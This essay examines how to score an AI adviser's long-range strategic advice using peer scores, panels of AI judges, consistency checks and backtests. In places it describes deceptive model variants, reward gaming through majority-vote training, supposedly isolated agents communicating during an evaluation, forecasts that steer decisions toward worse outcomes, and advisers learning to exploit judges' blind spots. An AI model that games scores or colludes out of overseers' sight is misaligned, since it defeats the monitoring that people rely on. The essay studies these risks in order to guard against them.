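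The score might only measure resemblance, since copies of one model write alike. Qiu and colleagues tested this with honest and deceptive versions of models from three developers, and weaker experts were still better at telling the honest versions from the deceptive ones. But the deceptive versions were told only to give convincing false answers, not to agree on the same one, so the test doesn't cover models that agree because they have all learned the same mistake.

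Qiu and colleagues used only test questions with known answers so that they could check whether the score worked. On such questions, at least some honest participants often know the answer, and the score has to identify participants who are hiding it. The experiments don't show what happens when none of the participants knows the truth, as with a plan whose result is six years away. They might then all be honest but wrong, or one might be right for reasons that the others' answers don't reflect. The low figure for the humanities suggests that the score may also work poorly where honest answers differ.

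### Models that adjust to one another

In *peer elicitation games*, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, one model answers a question and several others judge whether the answer is correct. Each judge receives a determinant-based peer score, then shifts its probabilities towards verdicts that would have scored higher. After ten rounds, the majority verdict goes back to the first model as feedback. The method works while the models are in use, without retraining them.

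With three 7B judges, the method beat the best alternative on all four tests:

| Test | Best alternative | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 18.1% | 22.5% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25 per cent, and none of the methods scored that high. The clearest gains were on questions the models could already answer fairly often.

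On MMLU, the strongest judge improved from 63 to 68 per cent, while the two weaker judges rose from 42 and 46 per cent to 69. Because the strongest judge also improved, the weaker ones can't simply have copied it. But the three may also have become less independent because they adjusted to one another.

The honesty guarantee is the same as for Kong's payment. Chen and colleagues also prove that after T rounds of learning, a judge's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and that judges eventually settle on the honest equilibrium. These two results assume that the judges start close to honesty and stay there, so they support using the method to keep judges honest but provide little evidence about whether it would reform dishonest ones.

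The proofs also assume that the judges' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the models run separately. Separate runs stop the judges from copying one another, but the judges may still have learned the same mistakes in training. Kong's honesty guarantee still holds if they have, but a majority verdict is less reliable if the judges tend to be wrong together.

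### Training on the majority's answer

Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, without using experts or determinants. A model can exploit this by always answering 0, but the training can also fail when the model does not exploit the reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward always goes to the answer the model considers most likely, training drives the probability of that answer to 100 per cent, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each question 40 per cent of the time, and that this answer is right on some questions but wrong on others, where the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time. Training would then raise the model's accuracy from 40 to 100 per cent on the first group of questions and lower it from 30 per cent to zero on the second.

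| Questions where the most common answer is right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 60% |
| 10% | 31% | 10% |

Agreement rises from 40 to 100 per cent in both cases. Training improves accuracy only if the right answer starts out as the most common one on more than a third of the questions, and an organiser without the correct answers can't tell whether it does.

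This is most likely to go wrong on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, for which its majority answers were nearly always wrong. By the end of training, almost all of its attempts at a problem agreed and its accuracy had fallen to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that the only model to remain stable through prolonged training was one specialized in mathematics, working on mathematics problems.

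There are also many successes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025), among others, in which training without correct answers recovered most of the improvement that correct answers would have given. It explains that each update combines many different problems, so the errors in the majority answers partly cancel while the useful changes add up. Training on correct answers still gave better final results, and majority-vote training mostly made a model's single attempts more reliable. In the first row of the table, for example, single attempts caught up with what a majority vote would already have achieved.

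The score used by Qiu and colleagues would remove the reward for answering 0 every time, because an expert that had seen a few examples would expect that answer. It would still reward agreeing on a different wrong answer to each question, because the expert could predict that answer only by seeing the source's answer. Their training experiment didn't test this risk. They fixed the pairs of answers before training began, so the model's new answers were never used to judge later ones.

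### What shared mistakes cost a panel

Using several models protects against these failures only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. If this pattern has continued, panels of newer models may be less independent than panels of older ones. (A measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) also takes account of agreement on right answers and of the probabilities that models give.)

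Language models also make correlated errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference to the models' correlations.

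The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of events that each have a true probability of 0.7, and their estimates miss it by small, independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. If error means the difference between a forecast and the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, their errors have a correlation of about 0.95, because both forecasts are compared with the same unpredictable outcome. Correlations from studies of people who answered other kinds of questions aren't directly comparable.

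The cost of correlated errors is easy to calculate. Suppose n equally accurate judges each make errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of their judgments then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent judges would get the same variance with only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

members, which is the panel's *effective number* of judges. Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones.

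| Error correlation | Three judges are worth | Ten judges are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the average correlation from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. If that correlation came only from shared mistakes, asking all three models would be little better than asking one.

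If an agency already had ten judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.6, an eleventh of the same kind would raise the effective number of judges only from 1.56 to 1.57. An equally accurate judge whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.56, provided that the agency gave this judge's opinion 39 per cent of the total weight.

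## Scoring an AI system's strategic advice when results are years away

The water agency can't score its AI system's plan with any one method, because the plan mixes forecasts that will resolve soon, forecasts that will take six years to resolve, and judgments that no event will ever settle. The agency can score the *adviser*, the AI system that wrote the plan, on the forecasts that resolve soon. For everything else, the adviser's only score is the verdict of a panel of judges, so the agency also needs evidence that the panel can tell a good plan from a bad one.

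### Building the scheme

1. The adviser restates its plan as separate claims, each with a number or a probability, before anyone comments on it.
2. Staff mark each claim as resolving soon, late or never.
3. Staff choose a method for each claim.
4. Staff mix anchor questions into the judges' work, unmarked.
5. The agency picks AI judges from several developers and adds human ones.
6. The agency writes down which results would show that the scores aren't working, and what it will do then.

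After step 3, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Resolves | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Leak repairs will cut losses by a tenth before spring | Soon | Brier penalty on the adviser's own forecast |
| The reservoirs will be above 60% full next September | Soon | The same, with the event also serving as a signpost |
| The city will not ration water for six years | Late | Judges' forecasts, scored against a better-informed panel in year two and the fact in year six |
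| The plan will prevent 12 days of rationing compared with the existing policy | Never | Reciprocal scoring by two separate teams |
| The plan strikes a reasonable balance between cost and risk | Never | None |

The city council should judge the last claim. People who disagree about how much a dry tap matters aren't making a mistake that scoring could detect. The Bayesian truth serum might make residents answer a survey more candidly, but the majority's view wouldn't make the balance right.

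Even when a claim will never resolve, the agency can sometimes test part of it soon. Suppose 40 similar districts are waiting for leak repairs. If the agency randomly chooses 20 to repair first, it can compare the two groups within a year. The comparison measures the effect of the repairs, but not of the whole plan.

For step 4, old plans with known results are one kind of anchor. Another is a plan into which staff have inserted a serious mistake, such as counting the same river twice. Suppose the agency plants 20 such mistakes and requires the panel to find at least 16. A panel that finds each one with probability 0.9 will pass 96 per cent of the time, and one that finds each with probability 0.5 will pass less than 1 per cent of the time. (A strong adviser's own mistakes may be harder to spot than any that staff think up.)

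Step 5 matters because language models share many errors. Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges. Adding two engineers who are as accurate as the models, and whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with everyone else's, would raise this to about 2.2 judges if the verdicts were weighted optimally. The engineers would add much less if they got their verdicts from a chatbot.

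Without step 6, whoever bought the system can usually find an excuse for a bad result. The agency could commit to dropping the peer scores if the judges who score highest on them do no better than the others on anchors, and to ignoring the whole panel if it misses too many planted mistakes.

### A filled-in scorecard

All the figures in this scorecard are invented.

| Test | Pass mark set in advance | Result |
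|---|---|---|
| Adviser's Brier penalty on 60 claims that have resolved | Below 0.19, the penalty for following the trend | 0.15 |
| Groups of related forecasts that contradict one another | Under 20% | 12% |
| Old plans that the panel judged correctly, out of 40 | 28 | 31 |
| Planted mistakes that the panel found, out of 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Days of rationing prevented, medians of two teams | Within 5 days of each other | 12 and 10 |
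| Chance that the plan is sound, AI judges | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| Chance that the plan is sound, human judges | 0.625 | **0.45** |

The pass mark of 0.625 depends on how much the city could gain or lose. Suppose that, compared with the existing policy, a sound plan would gain the city $30 million and an unsound one would lose it $50 million. Adopting the plan then gains money on average only if the chance that it is sound is above 50/80.

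The AI judges favour adoption and the human judges don't. Averaging them gives 0.65, just enough to adopt the plan, for an expected gain of about $2 million. But the average hides the most useful information on the scorecard, which is that two groups of competent judges disagree. The agency should find out which claim divides them. Here the plan assumes that the city's aquifer refills every winter, so staff ask both groups about that:

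| | Chance that the aquifer refills | Plan sound if it does | Plan sound if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Human judges | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The two groups nearly agree about the plan but disagree about whether the aquifer will refill. Suppose a survey would settle that question. If the aquifer will refill, the agency adopts the plan and expects to gain $20 million. If it won't, the agency keeps the existing policy and loses nothing. With both groups weighted equally, the expected gain is about $12.5 million with a survey and $2 million without one, so the survey is worth up to about $10.5 million. In the meantime, the agency can start the leak repairs, which are useful either way, and postpone the pumping.

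The adviser's good record on 60 resolved claims doesn't break the tie, because those claims were about the next few months. A bad record would have been more informative. If the judges had approved a plan whose early forecasts were failing, the agency should have trusted the forecast results over the judges and asked what the judges had missed. If the panel had failed on the anchors, the agency should have ignored its opinions in the last two rows.

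When no survey can resolve the disagreement, the agency should treat the range from 0.45 to 0.85 as its uncertainty and prefer steps it can reverse.

### More questions and more runs

Scoring forecasts takes many questions, and AI judges can answer far more of them than human judges can. Suppose each event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. The agency would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in their Brier penalties at the usual significance level. With 100 old water plans, it could reliably detect only errors of about 26 percentage points or more.

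Bosse and colleagues automatically generated 1,499 questions, enough to distinguish between models. Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier penalty of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Looking up an answer carefully took a person 13 minutes, so checking the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours. But the questions all resolved within about three months, and few resembled a water plan.

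The agency can also ask an AI judge the same question many times in separate sessions, whereas a human reviewer couldn't answer it afresh each time. The spread of the AI's answers shows how much of a verdict is due to chance, and it can be large. When researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning, o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave noticeably different probabilities more than half the time.

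Running a model more times removes chance variation but leaves the errors that all its copies share. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their questions, and used Claude Opus 4.5, from a different developer, when the copies disagreed. The three copies alone would have cancelled no questions. Opus, which saw only the 131 disputed questions, made all five cancellations. A human check suggested that about 4 per cent of the whole set, roughly 60 questions, should have been cancelled. The copies tended to accept snippets of search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

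The judges' runs must also be isolated from one another in practice. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated during an evaluation. An agency that relies on independent verdicts should therefore check its judges' network access and logs.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

The agency can find some errors in the adviser's forecasts without waiting six years, by checking whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of low reservoirs at 0.30, and the chance of rationing if they are low at 0.45. The chance of both is then 0.135. If the adviser gives 0.20 when asked about both together, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

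Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind. They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.010, which they count as a failure. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is 0.057. Both sums are off by 0.10, but the same error matters more near 0 or 1.

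They then tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose answers the researchers knew but which were settled after the models' training data ended. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier penalty. A high correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
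|---|---|---|
| One conditional forecast, as in the reservoir example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A chain of two conditional forecasts | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Either of two events" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks look the most useful for the agency, whose signposts depend on conditional forecasts. But the study covered few forecasters, and when ten checks are tried, some will do well by luck. Models that do better on one task also tend to do better on others. Error rates on a general exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier penalty on the same two sets of questions.

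Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A forecaster who assigns every event a probability of 0.5 passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. Its answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. An agency can still use contradictions to find weak spots in a plan, but an adviser that has learned to avoid them may be no better at forecasting. A set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028 will allow a longer test.

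### Tests on past decisions

The agency could also give an AI system the facts a city had when it chose a past plan, ask for advice, and compare that advice with what happened. This takes minutes instead of years, but it only works if the system doesn't already know the result.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the answer gets out:

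- The question can give it away. If a test in 2026 asks whether a city will ration water before 2030, and the examiner already has the answer, it must be "yes", because nobody can know a "no" until 2030. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test, and at least 10 per cent in another, had this kind of flaw.
- Searches limited to old pages still reflect later events. A search for "Wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.
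- Training data may run past the date that the developer states. A buffer of a few months helps, and a model's release date is a safe limit if nobody updates it afterwards.
- The system may have read human forecasts of the same event and be repeating them.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a common test for leaked answers, comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training data end, doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would take for leakage. Models have more information about the period just before their data end, so their forecasts get worse as that period recedes. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this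 legitimate advantage from memory.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, the forecast would have been 0.6 for an event that then happened, giving a Brier penalty of 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.8, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

One remedy is to compare the adviser with an older model whose training data end before all the test questions. Suppose the adviser's penalty is 0.10 on questions from before its cut-off and 0.16 on later ones, while the older model's penalties on the same sets are 0.17 and 0.20. The older model's rise of 0.03 can't be due to leakage. If outdated knowledge raises both models' penalties equally, the other 0.03 of the adviser's rise is due to leakage, and without leakage its penalty on the earlier questions would be about 0.13.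 A second remedy is to look for a sudden jump in the penalty at the cut-off date, since outdated knowledge should raise it gradually. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage at the cut-off in one case. They found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the ordinary test, though they could have missed small leaks.

Strategic advice is harder to test on past cases. A real six-year test in 2026 needs a model whose training data end in 2020, and such a model is far weaker than the adviser. If the agency instead tested the adviser on a plan from 2020 whose final result arrived last month, the adviser would already know about most of those six years, so the test would only measure how well it forecasts a few months ahead.

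Old records also can't show what would have happened under the other policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is working on this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to measure the decision's effect. The agency could run a similar test on a computer model of its reservoirs, but any mistake in the model's rainfall would affect the results.

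### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's continuously updated test. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

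The human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. The institute lists the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more important objection for the water agency is that ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, taken from ten days before their forecasts are due, whereas a city's six-year water plan has no market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Answering 0.5 every time scores 50 on the benchmark's scale, and copying the price shown would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they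 saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, though they lack the tools and tuning of the best entries.

Results from live competitions agree with ForecastBench's. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The article also says that entrants to Metaculus's competitions aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

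In a more controlled comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points a question, which is well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency should prefer a few good AI judges to a crowd of mediocre ones.

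None of this tests advice over six years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. One forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent ones haven't existed long enough to check. Strategic advice also depends on conditional forecasts of what will happen if the agency does one thing or another. Astral Codex Ten says AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there believed the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

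### Advice that judges can't follow, and advice that changes events

An AI adviser may soon be better informed about water than any of its judges. Qiu and colleagues argue that peer scores can still work, because a well-informed model can often predict a less informed model's mistakes, while the reverse is harder. But if only the adviser has detected that an aquifer is draining, peer scoring won't reward it for reporting it.

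The agency can narrow the gap by making the adviser show its evidence in pieces that weaker judges can check. An engineer who couldn't have built the groundwater model can still compare its inputs with the readings from the wells. This works less well when the adviser's case rests on a judgment about the way many pieces fit together.

The adviser's forecasts can also change what they predict, and even a proper scoring rule can then reward the adviser for causing a worse outcome. Suppose the plan relies on buying water from a neighbouring city. If the adviser says there is a 40 per cent chance that the deal will fail, the agency pursues it and it fails 40 per cent of the time. If the adviser says 95 per cent, the agency stops negotiating and the deal fails 95 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once made. The expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the first and 0.95 ×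 0.05 = 0.048 for the second, so the adviser scores better by giving the forecast that makes the deal more likely to fail.

To reduce this effect, the agency can ask the adviser what will happen if it negotiates and what will happen if it doesn't, and score only the forecast whose condition comes true. The adviser could still steer the agency towards whichever option is easier to predict. So someone other than the adviser should make the decision, and the agency should judge an adviser on how good the outcomes are as well as how accurately it predicted them.

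### A monitor, a ranking or a training reward

These scores are easiest to justify when people use them only to choose which plans to review. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans have a serious flaw, and the scorecard flags 7 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 sound plans. Engineers who read only the 25 flagged plans find most of the flaws with a quarter of the work. Each false alarm takes them a day, and because the adviser hasn't been trained on the scorecard, it has had little chance to learn how to game the scores.

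The danger is that engineers may skip the 75 unflagged plans because their scores look clean. Three of these plans are flawed, probably because the adviser and the judges share a mistake. If the engineers would otherwise have read the unflagged plans, the agency could be worse off than with no scores. Reading ten of them at random would uncover at least one of the three flawed ones about 35 per cent of the time, so over several rounds the agency would learn how many flawed plans its monitor misses.

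A score must meet a higher standard if it is used to rank advisers. The best argument for ranking AI systems is that they can all answer the same thousand questions, so an agency choosing between two can compare their records on facts before trusting either with a plan. But short-run records may not predict the quality of six-year advice, and peer scores may favour whichever adviser most resembles the judges.

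A ranking also rewards gambling, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out. Suppose every question depends on whether next year is dry, which is a toss-up. An honest adviser says 0.5 throughout and gets an average penalty of 0.25. A gambler who says 0.9 throughout gets 0.01 in a dry year and 0.81 in a wet one. The gambler's expected penalty is higher, at 0.41, but the gambler has an even chance of coming first. The agency can make gambling less likely to succeed by using questions from many regions and years. It should rank advisers mainly on resolved facts and use peer scores only to separate advisers whose records are close.

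A substitute for the outcome would be most valuable in training, because a developer can't wait six years between updates. Training an adviser only on facts that arrive within months may also teach it to neglect anything that happens later. Peer scores can sometimes help, since Qiu and colleagues used them to make a deceptive model more truthful. But their questions had known answers, and most of the models supplying answers were honest. Models trained on majority votes can also settle firmly on wrong answers.

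Picking the highest-scoring of many plans is enough to show why training is so much more demanding. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a blind spot that makes the judges score it far above any honest plan. An agency that asks for a single plan will almost never receive one of these. If the adviser writes 1,000 plans and submits the highest-scoring one, the agency will receive such a plan about 63 per cent of the time. Training applies this selection repeatedly, so the adviser learns to produce such plans, on purpose or by habit.

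Training on the scorecard would also make it useless for monitoring, since an adviser that has learned to pass the tests will pass them whether or not its plans are sound. For six-year advice, the evidence so far supports training on resolved facts and keeping the judges' verdicts out of the reward. A developer who uses those verdicts anyway should keep a second panel, with its own anchors and planted mistakes, out of training. If the training judges' average rating rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the second panel's stays at 0.6, the adviser has learned to raise the training judges' ratings without improving its advice, and the developer should stop the training.
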